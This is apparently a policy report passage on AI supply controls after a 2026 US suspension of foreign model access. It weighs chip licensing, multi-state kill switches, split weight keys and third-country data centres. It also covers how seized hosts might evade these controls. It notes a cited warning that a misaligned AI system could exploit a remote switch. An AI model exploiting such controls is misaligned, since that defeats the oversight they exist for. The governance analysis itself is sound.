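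The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI models* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic offered at the end to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and to work with other companies on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

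The suspension withdrew a benefit as a penalty, but it had almost none of the other features of conditionality. Foreign users had broken no rule, so they could not regain access by changing their conduct. They could not see the evidence or appeal, and restoring their access depended on talks between Washington and an American company. The government may have been right to act quickly if the danger was real, but its partners still learned that good behaviour might not protect them.

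That lesson weakens any later promise to reward compliance. Suppose American AI is worth 10 to a partner and the best alternative is worth 4. If the United States cuts off only those who break the rules, a compliant partner is 6 better off than one that has been cut off. If a compliant partner also has a 30% chance of losing access, compliance is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 on average, and the advantage falls to 4.2. The partner then has reason to invest in its alternative. If that investment raises the alternative's value from 4 to 7, the advantage of complying falls to 2.1.

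At the beginning of June, before the order, the EU launched a programme to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. The suspension strengthened the case for the programme, and French politicians called for more support for the French developer Mistral. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) describes the order as the first use of an American "kill switch" that Europeans had feared. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes it as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

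The episode did make American threats to cut off a service more believable, because Washington had shown that it would stop a valuable one within hours, at a high cost to one of its own companies. A Gulf ruler thinking of passing chips to China would have noticed this, but also that Britain lost access despite doing nothing wrong. That gives him a reason to demand as many chips as possible at the start and to keep some ties with Chinese suppliers, both of which would reduce what the United States could later withhold.

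A supplier could keep the power to suspend access immediately in an emergency. It could also promise to show its evidence to the affected governments within a few days and to restore access by a fixed date unless an agreed panel objected. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls for a transatlantic forum for such disputes, though a forum of allies would not reassure Abu Dhabi or Beijing. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures. Such a law would also give foreign partners something firmer than an administration's assurances, if American courts were willing to enforce it against a president who claimed a threat to national security.

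## What can be taken back once it has been shared

When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, those users lost access within hours. The order could not have cut off a Gulf government that had a copy of the model on its own computers. A supplier may have a legal right to end cooperation in both cases, but that right is useful only to the extent that the supplier can recover or disable what it shared.

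### From remote access to know-how

The table ranks six things that members might share, from the easiest to withdraw to the hardest.

| What members share | What they can still stop | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a model | All further use, within hours | Answers it has already received |
| Future chip deliveries | Every chip not yet shipped | Chips that have arrived |
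| Installed chips | Spare parts, repairs and perhaps the chips themselves | Working computers, unless someone can disable them |
| Seats and votes | Future votes, if the rules allow removal | Past decisions and confidential reports |
| Model weights | Updates to the model | The whole model, in any number of copies |
| Know-how | Further teaching | Everything its engineers have learned |

Remote access is the easiest to take back because the model never leaves the supplier's computers. A recipient could still use saved answers to train a model to imitate it, so the supplier should limit bulk queries from the start.

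A supplier can cancel a future delivery just as easily, but the chips it has already shipped can become more useful even as some of them fail. If 10% fail each year while better training methods triple what each remaining chip can achieve, the stockpile becomes 2.7 times as useful every year.

A seat on the governing body is harder to place in the table. On paper, the other members can remove a state with one vote, but the state may be able to block that vote, and removal would not erase what it learned from inspection reports. Its voting power also doesn't degrade over time, and no engineer can disable it. A seat that lapsed unless the other members renewed it would belong much higher, beside future deliveries.

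Nobody can confirm that a government has deleted its last copy of a model's weights. A model that can help design a biological weapon remains dangerous even after better models appear.

Know-how is the hardest to take back because engineers can pass it on and use it to build the next model as well as the current one. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from his job in the Netherlands. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

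Some know-how, such as advice on preventing accidents, is harmless even if it can't be taken back. The ranking measures how hard something is to withdraw, so members also have to consider how much damage a recipient could do with it.

### The right of return in nuclear agreements

The United States has faced the same problem with reactors and nuclear fuel. According to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), the country can export them only under an agreement that normally meets nine conditions. One condition gives the United States the right to demand back what it supplied, along with any plutonium or similar material the recipient made with it.

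This right takes effect only if the recipient detonates a nuclear device or ends the safeguards agreement under which the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites.

American law has a longer list of reasons for stopping new exports, including a serious violation of safeguards and helping another country obtain nuclear explosives. The president can waive the cut-off if it would seriously harm American non-proliferation or security goals, and Congress then has 60 days to object. A state can therefore lose future deliveries without the United States gaining a right to recover earlier ones.

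The law also exempts the most powerful recipients. *The Public Health and Welfare*, a title of the U.S. Code, does not require a right of return in agreements with recognised nuclear-weapon states. This exception covers the United States' cooperation agreements with China and Russia. An AI agreement could easily repeat the pattern by setting strict recovery rules for the Emirates and none for China.

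The United States appears never to have used the right. Nicholas Burns, an American negotiator of the agreement with India, said of the right in 2007 that "it is a choice; it is not automatic", according to Carnegie's comparison of official statements. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States eventually stopped supplying fuel to the Tarapur power plant, leaving it "high and dry", according to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010). But the used American fuel stayed in India.

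Iran is a more worrying case for anyone supplying an autocracy. The United States gave the Shah's government a research reactor, which began operating in 1967. The 1979 revolution put a hostile government in charge of it, and the reactor later ran on fuel from Argentina. Recovery generally succeeds when the holder is willing. In 1994, for example, Kazakhstan let an American team fly out about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium left over from Soviet times.

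India later obtained an agreement with a weaker right of return. The agreement does not name a nuclear test as a trigger, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011). Either side can demand its material back once it has given one year's notice that it is ending the agreement and has stopped cooperating, but it must make the demand before the year ends. The Arms Control Association reports that the State Department assured a House committee that the United States could still require the material's return after a test.

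The United States also promised to support an Indian reserve of nuclear fuel. Indian officials said the reserve could last for the lifetime of the reactors, in which case an American cut-off would have little effect. A Gulf state with several years' supply of spare chips would be in much the same position.

Two other conditions in these agreements may be more useful models than the right of return. Safeguards on supplied material continue for as long as the recipient has it, even if the agreement ends. The recipient also needs American consent before it reprocesses the material or passes it to another country. An AI agreement could keep supplied chips under inspection after a member leaves, and require consent before anyone moves them. A government that expelled the inspectors after leaving would be breaking a duty that still applied to it, though somebody would have to enforce that duty.

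The US nuclear agreement with China shows that cooperation is much easier to stop before delivery. Congress approved the agreement in 1985 but barred export licences until the president certified that China would use the items peacefully. It suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. No president gave the certification until 1998, so the United States had no licensed reactors in China when the suspension began.

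### Chips that need a renewable licence

Engineers have proposed giving suppliers a practical way to disable chips they cannot retrieve. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has an unused allowance of computing, and the owner has to keep asking for more:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to whoever issues licences.
2. If the issuer approves, it returns a digitally signed message containing that number and a new allowance.
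3. The chip checks the signature. The random number prevents the owner from using an old licence twice.
4. The chip subtracts each computation from the allowance. At zero, it stops or becomes very slow.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a person could also carry the requests and licences by hand, so a military data centre would not need an internet connection. In one version, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal speed. Intel already uses a similar commercial principle, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

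The quickest version would change only the firmware, the basic software stored on the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support it within a year if they have certain common security features, which Nvidia's H100 seems to have. A stronger version would build the licence check into the circuits. One design puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

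If a host government seizes a data centre, licensed chips keep running until their allowance runs out. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, ten times the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A three-day allowance would keep a seized cluster close to the limit, but a lawful data centre would also stop after three days if a cyberattack disabled the licence issuer.

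The host could also try to remove the licence check. Some designs guard against this by sealing the chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip's secrets or permanently disables the chip if someone breaks in. Even a perfect seal would not restrict unlicensed chips that the host made itself.

### Switches held by several states

A single licence issuer would have enormous power over everyone who bought the chips. Several states could share that power, and Forethought's plan for a joint AI project would give the leaders of all nine founding members access to "kill switches" for its data centres. The plan does not specify whether one founder could use a switch alone.

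The switch could work in two ways. A command switch stops the chips when it receives an order, so a host could defeat it by cutting the cables. A licence switch stops the chips unless they keep receiving permission to run, so cutting the cables would only make them stop sooner. Members worried about seizure should therefore prefer a licence switch.

With a licence switch, a strict voting rule may give every member a veto. If all nine founders must sign each renewal, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. If only six must sign, stopping the chips takes four refusals, whereas if six must agree to a shutdown order, four refusals keep the chips running. Negotiators therefore have to specify whether a two-thirds majority is needed to renew the licence or to shut down the chips.

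Suppose each founder has a 2% chance each year of mistakenly wanting a shutdown, and that if one founder seizes a data centre, each of the other eight has a 70% chance of acting against it. If their decisions are independent, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Chance of a mistaken shutdown in a year | Chance of stopping a real seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Any one founder can stop the chips | 17% | Over 99% |
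| Four founders can stop them by refusing to renew | Under 0.01% | 94% |
| Six founders must agree to stop them | Under 0.01% | 55% |

A switch that any one founder can use could also be used for coercion. New Zealand, or a future government of any founder, could threaten to halt the whole project unless it received a larger share of the profits. Requiring six founders to agree avoids this, but a founder that seizes a data centre could then block the shutdown with the support of only three others, which the United States could probably get.

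The middle rule looks best in the table partly because the founders are assumed to decide independently. One convincing but false intelligence report could mislead four founders at once, and pressure from a powerful host could silence more than four. The members could also let any founder stop the chips for three days once a year, and require the support of others for a longer stop. This would limit the damage from a false alarm, although nine founders acting in turn could still stop the project for 27 days a year.

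Nobody has built such a system for AI. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance* found no prototype of chips that need cryptographic approval from several parties for training runs. It lists unsolved problems, including what happens if one party does not answer. Counting silence as consent could let seized chips keep running when a message is blocked, but counting it as refusal could let a power cut in one capital stop everyone's chips.

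### Dividing the model weights

Forethought also proposes encrypting the project's weights and distributing parts to the nine founders, so that unlocking the weights would require six of them. The simplest way to do this is to divide the key rather than the weights.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for sharing a key among members so that only a chosen number of them together can recover it. Suppose any two members should be able to recover the key. The organisers treat the key as a number and draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that height. They give each member a different point on the line. Two members can draw the line through their points and read off the key, but a member with only one point could draw a line from it to any possible key. If recovery should need six members, the organisers use a more complicated curve that takes six points to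 determine, so five members together still learn nothing about the key.

Governments and companies already use divided keys. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, has given parts of a backup key to seven people, and any five can help restore it. Using such a key to give rival states joint control of a frontier model is still a proposal.

A host that seized only an encrypted copy of the weights could not use it. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a host that seized a running machine might copy them from its memory. Chip designers offer Confidential Computing to prevent this, but *Hardware-Level Governance* judged in April 2026 that the technology was not ready to protect work spread across the large clusters that frontier models need. Forethought itself proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible".

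Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a thief might need to break into only one device to extract a model, whereas an illegal training run would require breaking into many. A chip can therefore be secure enough to enforce a training limit but not to protect the weights of the model it runs.

The founders also lose some control once they unlock a model. Four of them could refuse to unlock it again after a restart, but they could not remove the key from a copy that was already running. Licensed chips would help, because the machine holding the decrypted weights would stop when its licence expired.

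### Data centres in third countries

Members could keep important equipment outside the state that wants to use it, an option that Scher and colleagues raise as a barrier to withdrawal. For example, a Gulf government might use a supervised cluster in Switzerland over the internet. If the government broke the rules, the operator could close its account, and there would be no chips in the Gulf to seize.

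Similar arrangements exist outside AI. The IAEA owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply. Iran sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015 under the nuclear deal. Estonia stores copies of essential government data in Luxembourg, in a facility with protections like those of an embassy. No comparable site exists for an AI agreement, although companies routinely run ordinary data centres abroad.

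If the equipment is moved to another country, the new host could seize it instead. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze around $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves, much of it held in Belgium. Many people thought the freeze was justified, but it showed that a country holding another's property may not stay neutral in a war. Members could reduce the risk by using several hosts and by using licensed chips at the foreign sites, so that the computers would stop working within days if a host seized the building.

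Third-country siting is more practical for a state with few chips of its own. The United States and China would have to move so much equipment abroad that neither is likely to agree. China could also build more at home.

### What exists in late 2026

The ratings of the chip technologies below rest mainly on *Hardware-Level Governance*, which dates from April 2026.

| Control | Status | Who can trigger it | If the host seizes the site |
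|---|---|---|---|
| Ending remote access | In use | The supplier, or a government that can order it to act | Nothing is lost if the computers are elsewhere |
| Licences in firmware | Published design | The issuer, by refusing renewal | Chips run until the allowance ends, unless the host alters the firmware |
| Off-switches built into chips | Detailed designs, no working prototype | The issuer | As above, but tampering is harder |
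| Licences from several states | Proposal only | One state or several, depending on the rule | Chips stop if enough states refuse renewal |
| Divided weights | Divided keys in use, shared control of a frontier model only proposed | Six of nine founders unlock, four can refuse | A locked copy is useless, but a running one may be exposed |
| Third-country sites | Precedents outside AI | The operator, or the country where the site is | The new host gains control unless another lock stops the chips |

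The built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and perhaps another four years to spread widely. If an agreement were signed in 2027, most chips might not have them until the 2030s. Until then, members would depend on firmware, inspectors and careful choice of location.

### Crises and security flaws

A shared switch could become dangerous in a crisis. Suppose China could disable American chips that help run hospitals and air defences. If the two countries came close to war over Taiwan, American officials might fear that China would begin an attack by shutting the chips down, and disable the switch first. China could mistake this for the start of a forbidden training programme.

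The licence servers would also be targets. An attacker who destroyed them could stop every chip that depended on them without going near a data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that criminals or even a misaligned AI system might exploit a remote switch. It suggests limiting such controls to a narrow set of uses where fast enforcement is especially valuable. Covering only large training clusters would spare the hospitals, but the same chips can serve both, so inspectors would have to prevent operators from using exempt chips for training.

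Engineers might also leave flaws in the controls, by accident or on purpose. Some experts suspect that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the chips' security together, or that each could supply its own security processor and let the chip work only if both processors produced the same result. The second processor might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

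They also propose taking apart one device in every thousand. The chance of finding at least one altered device would be about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if an attacker had altered 1,000 of them, but only 0.1% if the attacker had altered a single device to steal a model.

Some proposals would let members update the rules on every chip only if enough of them signed. This prevents one state from rewriting the rules alone, but it can also protect a state that cheats. A state that secretly found a flaw in the chips could refuse to sign the repair, leaving itself free of the limits while the other members were still bound by them. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make such agreements unacceptable to important states. Letting a smaller number of members approve urgent repairs would help, provided they could not use this power to add new restrictions.

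### Sovereignty and the supplier's own restraint

Many governments will not want foreigners to be able to switch off their computers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained a backdoor. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. A treaty would make a kill switch public and give China a say in its use, but China would still have to trust hardware designed by an American company.

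The supplier may also be poorly constrained, as the cut-off of June 2026 showed. If Washington alone issued licences for the Emirates' chips, it could withhold them over a trade dispute as easily as over a secret training run. The Emirates' lack of free courts would not make it any more legitimate to withhold licences over trade.

Defenders of shared controls reply that the controls would also bind the supplier. Forethought's plan includes the switches and divided weights mainly because the United States might otherwise seize the project after building AGI. The other eight founders could stop the American data centres, and the United States could not unlock the weights without at least five of them. A Gulf state or China might accept a switch more readily if the supplier's own chips had the same one.

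This reply is right about the rules but less convincing about the hardware. Half of the project's chips would be on American soil, and American companies would probably have designed most of them, so the US government would be the one most likely to be able to remove the locks. Aarne and Petrie mention an arrangement in which each bloc designs the protective enclosure for the other bloc's chips, so that neither has a reason to leave a weakness it could exploit at home. European and Asian founders could similarly insist on designing the locks for the American sites.

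Recipients may also want some sharing to be irreversible. Aarne and Petrie describe a way for a state to give others a model that they could run privately on protected chips. The recipients could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the supplier could not take the model back. This would reassure a state that feared falling behind, but a supplier should treat the transfer as permanent, because nobody abroad could stop the recipient's next ruler from using the model to find dissidents.

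### An order of sharing

Members could begin by sharing accident warnings and safety advice, which do little harm even though nobody can take them back. The first valuable benefit should be remote access to a model running on computers the recipient does not control, with limits on bulk use and a written procedure for suspending access.

Chips could follow in small deliveries, first to inspected data centres run by foreign companies. Before allowing a weakly accountable government to own large numbers of chips, members should test whether they can disable them. A drill would be more informative than a legal opinion. With the host's consent, members could let the licences for one cluster expire, then ask the host's engineers to try to restart it.

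A state that has complied with limits it had some reason to break could next receive a temporary seat without a veto. Before anyone occupies the seat, the members should agree on how to remove it.

The members should keep frontier weights encrypted and outside the recipient's territory until chips can protect a running model from the government that controls the data center. Even then, a state that can use the model remotely seldom needs its own copy. The members should share methods for making models more powerful last, and only if they are willing to let the recipient's future rulers have them too, including rulers who have left the agreement.
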